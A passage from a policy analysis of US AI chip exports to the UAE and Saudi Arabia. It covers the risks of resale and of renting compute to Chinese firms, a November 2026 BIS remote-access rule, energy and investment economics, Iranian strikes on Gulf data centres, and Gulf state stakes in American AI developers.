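The risk of resale also varies by buyer. If G42 and Humain resold their chips, they would jeopardise years of future supply for a comparatively small profit. A little-known trading company in Dubai has much less to lose, and the UAE's ports and airports handle goods for the whole region. BIS therefore had good reason to keep a licence requirement for unlisted companies in the UAE when it eased the rules for G42.

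### Renting the chips out

A Chinese company could instead rent computing time at a data centre in Abu Dhabi, send its data and programs over the internet, and download the finished model. Inspectors would not detect this by counting the chips, because none would have left the data centre.

For most of the period since the first Gulf licence requirements, it was unclear whether American law forbade data centres there from renting computing power to Chinese companies. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether the ban covered such rentals. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

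Chinese companies took advantage of this, mostly in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as data centres there rented capacity to Chinese customers. The same method would work in the Gulf, where the planned sites are very large.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to restrict such rentals, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides or will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered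 in China, even if the company itself is in Dubai.

The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, or at most 300 GB300s, which fill about four racks. That is a small share of a large site, since the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could hold about 100,000 GB300s. But 750 H100s could complete the main training run for V3, DeepSeek's leading model of December 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the run took 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China.

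The drafters tried to block several obvious ways around the limit:

- BIS adds together data centres that operate as one pool, so an operator cannot split a large customer between linked buildings.
- The limit also applies to a customer from another country who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.
- If a data centre refuses to give its supplier information on who owns its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about any forbidden use.
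- An operator that later starts renting too much capacity to Chinese companies needs permission for the change, even if it bought the chips legally from someone else.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright. The rule also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as a social media feed. A Chinese company could still rent less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for training one large model, which needs closely linked chips, but could work well for running finished models.

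G42 does not currently need a licence to import chips, but the rule still applies to it, because BIS stated in the Federal Register in July that the exemption did not override restrictions on how buyers use the goods. The rule also applies to Microsoft and OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. In Saudi Arabia, it applies in addition to the licence that Humain already needs for each import.

Any Gulf data centre that was already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Without one, it faces "future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Losing access to new chips would be a severe penalty for companies planning to expand as much as G42 and Humain.

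The rule may be vulnerable in court. BIS now says that its 2023 control always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, but Morrison Foerster calls this reading contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its powers over remote access. An operator could cite that support as evidence that BIS did not think it already had those powers. The rule also depends on customer checks, which front companies can get past.

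The same rule abolished BIS's programme for approved foreign data centres, which required applicants to disclose their customers and accept on-site inspections by American officials. Washington has therefore placed a new limit on Chinese customers but given up one ready-made way to check that data centres follow it.

### People and know-how

Engineers who build and run large clusters learn skills such as how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. They can take this knowledge to their next job or share it with a research partner. BIS export controls can cover technical documents and some software, but not general skills like these.

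Gulf universities have worked openly with Chinese partners. In 2023 King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia developed an Arabic language model, AceGPT, with the Chinese University of Hong Kong's campus in Shenzhen. The Financial Times reported that some people at the Saudi university feared it could lose access to American chips because of the collaboration. Such projects create lasting contacts between Chinese researchers and institutions that buy American hardware, but they produce published research and so are not evidence of secret transfers.

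The report about G42 and Chinese missiles is the most serious evidence for this route. The reported transfer involved software and expertise, so neither location checks on chips nor limits on renting them would have stopped it. But China has far more AI engineers than the Gulf, so it would probably gain less from Gulf know-how than from Gulf chips.

### Models and data

A thief who copied the weights of an American model in Abu Dhabi could send them to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on weights and removed the control in November 2026. Protecting the weights therefore depends mostly on the companies and whatever security terms they have agreed with Washington.

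Chinese developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own model on large numbers of its answers. They can do this, a method called distillation, from any country where they can open an account, so Gulf data centres add little to the risk.

Data held by Gulf governments is more exposed. TAMM, a government services platform in the UAE, runs on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud, according to Lawfare. Most of the platform's data belongs to residents and contains no American technology. But if officials connected such a platform to an American model, their questions and the model's answers could pass through Tencent's systems. Lawfare suggests Washington should require Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud providers in sensitive areas, while accepting that a complete break with Chinese AI is unrealistic.

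### What each side would expect to see

When Washington delayed approvals, Gulf buyers preferred to wait for Nvidia rather than turn to Huawei. They needed US licences from October 2023, and G42 and Humain did not get their large approvals until November 2025. Over those two years, G42 gave up Huawei equipment, and Huawei's known offers in the region produced no confirmed sale.

Defenders of the deals can answer that the buyers waited because they expected Washington to approve the sales eventually. A permanent refusal might have sent them to Huawei, even if it could offer only a few thousand chips and a promise of more. The two-year wait is therefore evidence against the claim that the United States had to sell quickly and with few conditions, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had never sold.

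Critics would expect American technology to leak to China and Gulf governments to keep dealing with both the United States and China. Gulf governments clearly are still dealing with both. Tencent and Huawei still serve them, and Chinese companies are expanding in Saudi Arabia. Leakage is much harder to judge, because the missile allegation predates the deals and the first chips under the 2025 partnership reached the UAE only in the spring of 2026.

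The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the Commerce Department to publish the security and reporting requirements it had set for G42 and Humain, mainly so that companies would know what to expect. If the department also published audit results, outsiders could see whether the buyers were keeping their promises.

Even if all the chips licensed for G42 and Humain in November 2025 leaked to China, they would add only about a fifth as much computing power as Washington has approved for China directly.

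## Do energy, money and location justify building in the Gulf?

Data centres are a sensible investment for Gulf governments, but the United States has little need to build them there. American companies have built much larger sites at home in the same time, and Gulf funds can pay for data centres in any country. Iran has also attacked data centres in the region, so Emirati officials are rethinking most of the Abu Dhabi campus.

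Supporters often call the deals "diversification", a word that covers three claims: that Gulf states want income besides oil, that AI companies want more power and capital than the United States can supply quickly, and that the world may be safer if more countries hold computing power. These claims need to be tested separately, because even if Gulf states badly need new income, that may not give Washington a reason to sell them chips.

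### Income after oil

*The Rise of the Gulf States as Artificial Intelligence Powers* (2026), from the Israeli think tank INSS, describes how Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar are using oil and gas income to pay for AI before demand for those fuels falls. It quotes the Saudi finance minister: "Instead of exporting oil—we will export data."

How much this could earn depends on who owns the chips. As the landlord of a full 5 GW campus, the UAE might collect about $9 billion a year, a small fraction of its oil income. An owner could earn more. Suppose G42 rented out a gigawatt of GB300s, about 500,000 chips, at $3 an hour each. If every chip were in use all year, G42 would take in $13 billion. But a gigawatt costs $30 billion to $50 billion to build, mostly for equipment that lasts about five years, so replacing that equipment would cost roughly $6 billion to $10 billion a year. That leaves $3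 billion to $7 billion for electricity, staff, interest and profit.

Five such sites could bring in a useful income if rents stayed high as the chips aged, but they would not replace oil. The UAE isn't giving up oil soon. It recently decided to leave OPEC, and its ambassador in Washington expects the extra oil revenue to fund more investment, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's money man pledges accelerated US investment*. Data centres also create few lasting jobs, since most workers leave when construction ends.

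Gulf rulers also hoped that the United States would defend their countries if American technology companies depended on them. In Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*, published just before the war, Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies". Iran hit Amazon's data centres within days of the war's start, so the presence of an American company did not deter it. American weapons did help the UAE defend itself, as Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba wrote in a letter described in The National's *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says* (2026).

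### Is American electricity too scarce?

American data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and CSIS cites a projection that this share will triple by 2028. Permits and crowded grids slow new supply. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) describes a 732-mile power line from Wyoming to the Southwest that took more than 15 years between proposal and groundbreaking. China built a line of nearly 1,300 miles in under three years. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told KVIA that the United States had no immediate domestic solution.

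Gulf governments can in principle build faster, because they control the land, the power stations and much of the finance. But state direction can also produce waste. According to Kalra and colleagues, the cost of Neom, the Saudi crown prince's planned desert city, grew to $1 trillion even as the project's scope shrank.

The actual record of building favours the United States. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the two American sites.

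| Site | Work began | Computing power available in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Spring 2025 | 1,246 MW |
| Oracle's site for OpenAI, Abilene, Texas | Mid-2024 | 824 MW |
| First phase of the Abu Dhabi campus | 2025 | None confirmed; 200 MW nearly finished |

Colossus 2 grew this quickly partly because its owner put gas turbines near the site instead of waiting for a grid connection, which led to protests over air pollution. Not every American town will accept turbines nearby. Turbine makers also have backlogs of several years, but Gulf buyers face the same wait.

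American power supply is better than older figures suggest. In 2025, American companies added more than 50 GW of capacity, though much of it was solar panels, which produce far less than their rated power on average, and batteries, which only store electricity. Kalra and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States has added only about 1 GW of generating capacity a year since 2010, against China's 50 GW, but that is an average over years when old plants were closing and demand was flat.

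A shortage is still likely. Morgan Stanley projects that American data centres will be 32 GW short of power by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026). The Gulf could not fill much of that gap. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, Microsoft's 200 MW in the UAE and Qatar's 300,000 chips add up to about 1.8 GW, less than 6% of the gap, even if all are running by 2028. The other 4 GW in Abu Dhabi has no published opening date. At full load, the whole campus would use nearly as much electricity as the UAE's four nuclear reactors can produce, and those took from 2012 to 2024 to build.

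Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that much of America's electricity problem is regulatory, and that companies that need to build abroad for power could go to Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway. Those countries are democratic allies outside Iran's range, but they have not offered AI companies nearly as much money as the Gulf has.

Cheap power is only a modest reason to build in the Gulf. A 1 GW site running at full power all year uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. American industrial customers pay 8 or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, so if Gulf power cost half as much, the site would save about $350 million a year. Over five years that is about $1.75 billion, or 6% of the $30 billion it costs to build. Cooling would use up some of the saving, because summer heat makes it take more electricity in Abu Dhabi than in most of the United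 States.

Opening sooner is worth far more. At the rents assumed above, a one-gigawatt site that opens six months late would lose its owner $6.5 billion in revenue. The energy argument would therefore be strong if the Gulf reliably delivered sites sooner, but it has not yet done so.

### Gulf money can go elsewhere

Gulf funds are large investors in AI, but they supply only a small part of the industry's spending. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, the world's sovereign investors put $66 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, the Kuwait Investment Authority and Qatar's fund together accounted for about $23 billion of that. By 2026, annual investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion.

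This money does not have to be spent in the Gulf, because funds can also earn a good return from data centres in the United States or Germany. MGX joined a group led by the investment firm BlackRock that bought the American company Aligned Data Centers in a $40 billion deal. In September 2026 the UAE agreed to invest in German data centres with up to 1 GW of capacity, according to MEED's *UAE targets German data centres in €40bn deal* (2026).

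Gulf governments may invest less abroad if they can't also get chips for use at home. In that case, Washington would be allowing chip exports partly in exchange for investment, and it has to ask whether it's getting enough in return. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, warned against trading chips for promises that often include projects already under way.

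### Who lives within 3,200 kilometres?

The U.S. Department of Commerce said that nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, and promised these people "latency-friendly" services, meaning ones with little delay between a request and the response.

The population figure is too high. The countries and regions inside that circle have about 2.5 billion people, or 30% of the world's population. That total includes more than 90 million Iranians, with whom American sanctions forbid most business. Half of the people in the circle are in India, and the circle leaves out Kolkata and the rest of India's far east. Extending it to include all of India, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Kenya would raise the share to about 35%.

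Being near people is useful only if the work is sensitive to delay. A signal in optical fibre takes at least 20 milliseconds to travel from Mumbai to Abu Dhabi and back, and about 130 to northern Virginia and back. Real cables take longer routes, but the difference between the two trips is still only a little over a tenth of a second.

| Kind of AI work | Does an extra tenth of a second matter? |
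|---|---|
| Training a model | No; the links between chips inside the site matter instead |
| Agents that work for minutes or hours | Hardly |
| Written answers from a chatbot | Rarely, since a full answer takes seconds |
| Live conversation and interpreting | Yes, people notice the pause |
| Steering robots or vehicles | Yes, and even Abu Dhabi may be too far away |

The largest sites therefore have the least need to be near their users. Abu Dhabi is reasonably placed to serve customers of voice services in the Gulf, Pakistan and parts of East Africa, but a data centre in India would be even closer to Indian customers.

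Data laws often matter more than latency. A bank, ministry or hospital may have to keep its records inside its own country. That is a good reason for an Emirati hospital to use an Emirati data centre, but the same rule would keep an Indian or Saudi hospital's data out of Abu Dhabi unless its government accepted an arrangement such as a digital embassy.

The Gulf's position between continents is also a weakness. The research company TeleGeography estimates that cables under the Red Sea carry more than 90% of the data capacity between Europe and Asia (cited in UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*). Breaks there in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS. Two more cables broke near Jeddah in September 2025. Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on cables and land routes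 in the region by 2030, which should make such breaks less disruptive.

### Would the industry move abroad?

If energy and money do attract AI companies to the Gulf, the United States could lose control of an industry it now leads. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that because chips are scarce, any chip sold to a Gulf company is one that an American company cannot buy. The danger would remain even if only American companies in the region could buy the chips. Once one developer had cheap power and Gulf capital, its rivals would feel pressure to follow, and the United States might come to depend on the Gulf for AI as it once did for oil.

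They would still allow some sales. American companies could build data centres with partners such as G42 but would have to keep their largest operations elsewhere, and Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In *How to Gauge*, about a week later, they called tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. But they considered about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years too many for Saudi or Emirati companies, because they thought that number would put those companies on course for data centres of the largest size.

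That claim is out of date, because Colossus 2 alone now has the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s. The November 2025 ceilings for G42 and Humain totalled about 175,000 H100-equivalents, well below Colossus 2. But G42's ceiling has little effect while the company can import chips without a licence.

The industry has so far not moved to the Gulf. The region's documented share of world compute is well under 1%, and all the largest sites are in the United States. CSIS points out that the comparison with oil has limits, because no country controls compute the way an oil state controls its fields. A company that lost its data centre in Abu Dhabi could build another in Texas, though this might take two years and some customers would go elsewhere in the meantime.

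Janet Egan, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, objects on principle, telling TIME in *Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports* that she would not want a "non-democratic authoritarian regime" to lead such an important technology. Gulf states that only host American companies' machines are far from leading it, but her objection would apply if they began training top models on their own chips.

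### Has the UAE matched its data centres in the United States?

Defenders of the deals answer the offshoring objection by saying that the UAE must fund American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. If it does, the Gulf sites would come in addition to data centre growth in the United States.

American officials did use this promise when they approved the first chips. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025) reports that the licences followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a matching amount. According to Arabian Business, the official who described the arrangement would not say how much the chips or the investments were worth, so outsiders could not compare the two amounts.

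The best evidence of matching came in June 2026, when officials said the UAE and its partners had committed to build 5.7 GW of new computing capacity in the United States, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE 'ahead of schedule' to invest $1.4 trillion in US* (2026). The commitment exceeds the capacity of the whole Abu Dhabi campus, but no published list gives the sites, opening dates or Emirati share of the cost.

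Emirati money probably covers only part of the cost of the 5.7 GW of data centres. At $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, they would cost between $170 billion and $285 billion. Semafor reported that the UAE announced a little over $100 billion of American deals of all kinds, including trade, in the first year after Trump's visit. The partners must be paying for much of the rest, and some of them might have built the same data centres without the UAE.

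Buying an existing company adds capacity only if the new owners build more than the old ones would have. Aligned, for example, already had more than 5 GW of operating and planned capacity across the Americas when MGX's group agreed to buy it. Emirati companies visibly run much less capacity in the United States, where G42's two sites total less than 100 MW.

The wider $1.4 trillion pledge is even harder to check. Khaleej Times quoted Al Otaiba in May 2026 as saying the UAE had already invested a trillion dollars, a figure that probably includes holdings built up over decades. In October he wrote that the country had "purchased and invested" hundreds of billions, and mentioned more than $65 billion of Boeing aircraft orders. Buying aircraft helps American manufacturers but is not an investment in the United States. He said the plan was ahead of its first-year targets, but EconoTimes found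 that he had not disclosed the targets or an itemised total.

The Emirati fund ADQ and an American partner announced one of the largest data-centre plans in March 2025, two months before the chip agreement. TRT World's *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion investment framework in US* described it as a $25 billion programme for energy and data centres.

The matching promise also weakens the energy argument. If the UAE and its partners can find power for 5.7 GW in the United States, American electricity is not so scarce that the campus has to be in Abu Dhabi. Matching only partly addresses the critics' concerns. American users could turn to the U.S. sites if the Gulf sites failed, but the Emirati government would still control the land and electricity at the sites in the UAE.

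### What the war did

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in the first days its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain, and a second site in Bahrain was damaged in April, according to EnterpriseAM.

The effects lasted much longer than the attacks. In September Amazon still could not restore its services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. It had tried every way to recover the data that Bahraini customers had not moved before the site went offline, and it said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

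In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed its location. They said they would strike it if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, according to *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (Thubron, 2026). The Revolutionary Guards had also published a list of 18 companies, including G42. There is no public report of a hit on the campus.

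A ceasefire began on 7 April and Trump signed a preliminary peace agreement on 17 June, but talks broke down over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Grozi nam „największy kryzys stulecia”*. American forces still occasionally strike Iranian targets.

People familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the attacks had also led the UAE to start redesigning most of the campus as a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering putting some of it underground, and the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The new design would also include drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Work on the first gigawatt would continue, with some extra protection.

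G42 says work is going to plan, and it told Reuters that the project's details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. Both accounts can be true because the first phase is going ahead and the changes mostly concern the 4 GW that no one has started to build.

Spreading out the sites would make it harder for one attack to disable them all. It would also make the campus less useful for training a very large model, which needs fast connections between its chips, but would do little harm to the business of running finished models. American inspectors would have more places to visit. Burying the servers would not be enough to protect a data centre either. Andreas Krieg of King's College London told Al Jazeera that an attacker can disable one by cutting its power, cooling or network, according to UA.News.

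Protection also costs money. Nets and jammers are fairly cheap, but missile defences and underground halls are expensive, and insurance prices have risen sharply. The estimated cost of Stargate UAE had already risen from about $20 billion to more than $30 billion by January 2026, before the war, as Cabral reported in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*. If defences and insurance add more than 6% to the cost of a gigawatt over five years, they cancel the whole saving from paying half the American price for electricity.

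Iran has since made new threats. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority". It would punish governments and firms in the region that give money, land or energy to AI companies he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. In late November Mohsen Rezaei, who runs Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could strike American companies' data centres if Washington resumed the war. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said, according to Cook (2026) in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*.

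Rezaei predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. The Gulf has far too little of the world's compute for a crisis on that scale. Investors could still lose tens of billions of dollars, and the threat would become more serious if American companies came to rely on these sites.

Most companies have kept building. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, although only $2 billion of that was new. New commitments are rarer. Tahir Gok, a data-centre consultant, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about the region. Winter-Levy told the same outlet that data centres are "soft targets", large and easy to find on a map.

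### Do more holders mean less concentrated power?

The United States hosts about 72% of the world's AI compute, and five American companies own nearly as much. That is a good reason to want more countries and companies to own AI compute. If a few companies or one government controlled almost all advanced AI, everyone else would have to accept their terms. Capacity in other countries could give customers a choice, and it would survive if one host country suffered a war, a blackout or a bad government.

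The UAE presents itself as this kind of alternative. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in January 2026 that the country wanted to give "sovereign options" to countries that cannot build their own models. CSIS says the UAE has committed $1 billion to AI infrastructure and services in Africa. A Kenyan ministry might well get a better price or a better Swahili model because G42 was competing with Microsoft.

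But buying from G42 would still leave a country like Kenya dependent on the United States, because G42 would be selling time on American chips that it gets with Washington's permission. If Washington and Kenya fell out, G42 could hardly defy an American order to stop serving Kenya without risking its own supply. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that the UAE has also invested in the French developer Mistral and experimented with models based on Alibaba's, and concludes that this mix gives the Gulf states more options but doesn't make them independent. Al Otaiba put the Emirati position more strongly in May 2026: "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away."

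The number of people who make decisions within each holder of compute also matters. American companies compete with each other, answer to different shareholders, and can sue their government, which voters can replace. By contrast, members of the ruling families chair G42, MGX and Humain. Moving chips from several American companies to G42 would spread compute across more countries but could leave fewer people with a say over it.

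As long as Gulf states depend on American chips, they add little to the number of independent powers in AI. If they found another supplier, they could become a counterweight to Washington, but a few members of the ruling families would still control their computing power.

The strongest argument for giving Gulf states compute is that it could help protect against a bad American government. If a future president used control of AI to coerce other countries or his own citizens, working chips beyond his reach would help. Gulf chips would offer only a little protection, because they would age without American replacements and their owners might prefer to make a deal with such a president. Having more holders of compute would also make it harder to agree on any international limit on dangerous AI.

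Washington could spread compute more widely with the same number of chips. The 500,000 chips a year reportedly allotted to the UAE could be split equally among ten countries, potentially including several democracies. Within a country, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy prefer to divide chips among competing companies, because a government would struggle to nationalise and combine all those companies. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have each built their plans around one national company.

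## Does Gulf money influence the Americans who decide?

Gulf state investors own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The stakes are too small to control any of the companies, but the companies still have reasons to stay on good terms with these investors. The financial link to the American president is more direct. Four days before Donald Trump took office, a company tied to the UAE's national security adviser agreed to buy almost half of a Trump family business. No public evidence shows that this money bought a decision on chips.

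Most outside checks on the Gulf's rulers depend on Americans. An American company could refuse to serve a ministry that misused its models, and BIS could stop the supply of chips. Both checks are weaker if the people who would have to act stand to lose money by doing so.

### What Gulf states own

MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs, has stakes in all three developers, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi Arabia's Humain has invested in xAI. xAI's investors have held shares in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, since the two companies merged in early 2026.

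| Developer | Gulf state investor | What is public about the size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | Co-led a $122 billion round in March 2026; its own share is unpublished |
| Anthropic | MGX | Paper profit of about $20 billion on 19 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | Joined rounds in September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026; amounts unpublished |
| Anthropic | Abu Dhabi Investment Council | Described as a major backer; amount unpublished |
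| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Humain | $3 billion |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX | Joined a $20 billion round in January 2026; amount unpublished |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Qatar Investment Authority | Amount unpublished |

The figure for MGX's profit on Anthropic comes from an MGX spokesperson quoted in The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) on Anthropic's first day of trading. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at that day's close, so the profit alone equals a little over 1% of the company's value. MGX must own less than 5% of Anthropic, because Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the prospectus names only Amazon and Alphabet as holders of more than 5%.

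MGX's share of OpenAI is harder to estimate. *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, calls the March round MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion of the round's $122 billion, and individual investors about $3 billion, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. That leaves $9 billion for MGX, Microsoft and everyone else, so MGX bought at most about 1% of OpenAI in that round, in addition to its existing stake.

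Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI became a stake of about 0.24% in SpaceX after the two companies merged, according to Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI*. The Saudi state has a further indirect interest in SpaceX because its Public Investment Fund owns part of Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's investment company, which holds SpaceX shares (Fortune, 2026).

None of these stakes brings much voting power. Anthropic's seven founders share a special block of shares with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Buyers of ordinary voting shares divide the other 49.9%, so MGX has a few percent of the votes at most. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors under the structure the company adopted in October 2025. Musk controls SpaceX, so the 0.24% stake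 there gives its holder almost no influence.

### Influence without votes

An investor can still influence a company that will soon need more money. In the July 2025 staff memo that WIRED obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the prospect of future investment would give Gulf funds some soft power over the company, and that the largest sums might come with requests to build data centres in the region. He planned to take what Anthropic could get without such conditions and to refuse if the investors asked for more in return.

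Anthropic's position has improved since it listed on the stock market in November 2026, because it can now raise money from investors anywhere. OpenAI is still private and loses money. In October it was negotiating a funding round of about $30 billion with MGX and BlackRock, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company in that position would probably hesitate to cut off an Emirati ministry.

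MGX is also becoming a supplier of computing power. WAM reports that the data-centre companies in MGX's portfolio expected to have more than 8 GW under contract by the end of 2026. Much of this is in the United States, where Emirati rulers have no power to seize data centres. But AI developers are short of capacity, and a data-centre owner can favour one developer over another when leases come up.

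Gulf investors also depend on American companies. A fund with a $20 billion profit on Anthropic would lose money by damaging the company. The UAE needs American chips more than any of these developers needs any single investor. MGX also owns parts of three rival developers, so it gains little by pushing one of them into a bad decision that sends customers to another.

### How the companies explain themselves

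OpenAI presents its work with foreign governments as a way to spread "democratic" AI. When it launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, it described the programme as an alternative to authoritarian uses of AI, and its stated principles included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Two weeks later it announced the programme's first partnership, with the UAE.

"Democratic" could mean that a company from a democracy makes the AI, or that the government using it answers to voters. Only the first is true in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI can fairly argue that an American operator with its own rules on use is better for Emirati residents than a Chinese supplier with none. But its announcements about Stargate UAE contain no promise from the Emirati government to refrain from using AI to amass control, which OpenAI's own principle would require.

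Amodei told his staff in a memo that Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar because its competitors had access to Gulf capital and it would struggle to keep up without it. He accepted that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The Decoder contrasts the memo with his earlier argument that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

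He distinguished between taking Gulf money and building large data centres in the Gulf. The distinction has some merit, because a shareholder with a few percent of the votes cannot cut a data centre's power or send in soldiers. But the money is still not harmless. MGX's paper profit on Anthropic in November was more than twice the roughly $9 billion in yearly rent that a full 5 GW campus might bring in.

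The memo also reversed an earlier policy. In 2024, when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, CNBC reported at the time. But a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought about $500 million of those shares. An Emirati state fund was thus a shareholder more than a year before Amodei told his staff that Anthropic itself would approach Gulf investors.

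Two months after the memo, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The Qatari fund invested again in the February and May 2026 rounds, according to Darasha's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX also invested in both 2026 rounds and bought more shares when Anthropic went public.

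xAI combined the investment with a construction plan. Humain put in its $3 billion shortly after the two companies announced their 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN described the investment as building on that partnership and made no claim about democracy.

The table applies the same questions to all three.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it taken Gulf state money? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
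| Does it plan a data centre with a Gulf state company? | Yes, Stargate UAE, though it had signed no lease by September 2026 | None known | Yes, 500 MW with Humain |
| What reason has it given? | Spreading AI "rooted in democratic values" | Needing capital to keep up with rivals | A commercial partnership |
| Can it import chips into the UAE without a licence? | Yes | No | Yes |

BIS did not explain how it chose the companies on its list, so the last row does not show that Anthropic held back on principle.

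If Gulf money had changed what a company says about chip exports, the change should be easiest to see at Anthropic, which publicly defended strict chip controls in 2025 against Nvidia and Microsoft (Combs, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*). Amodei was still arguing for controls in January 2026, after the Qatari investment, and in June, after MGX had joined two funding rounds. He also still publicly listed undemocratic countries with large data centres among the actors that worried him, though he did not name the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as he had in the private memo. This is weak evidence that the money made him more careful, because people are often blunter in private.

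Such a comparison isn't possible for xAI, or for OpenAI, because OpenAI took Emirati money and Emirati projects over the same period. For all three companies, the harder test would come if a Gulf government that owned shares asked for something the company's rules forbid. There is no public record of this happening.

### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in autumn 2024. They founded it with Steve Witkoff, a property developer who became Trump's Middle East envoy, and two of Witkoff's sons.

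The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of January 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump, the president's son, signed the agreement four days before the inauguration, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*. *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reports that World Liberty confirmed the transaction to Fortune. The two men who signed for the buyer also held senior positions at G42.

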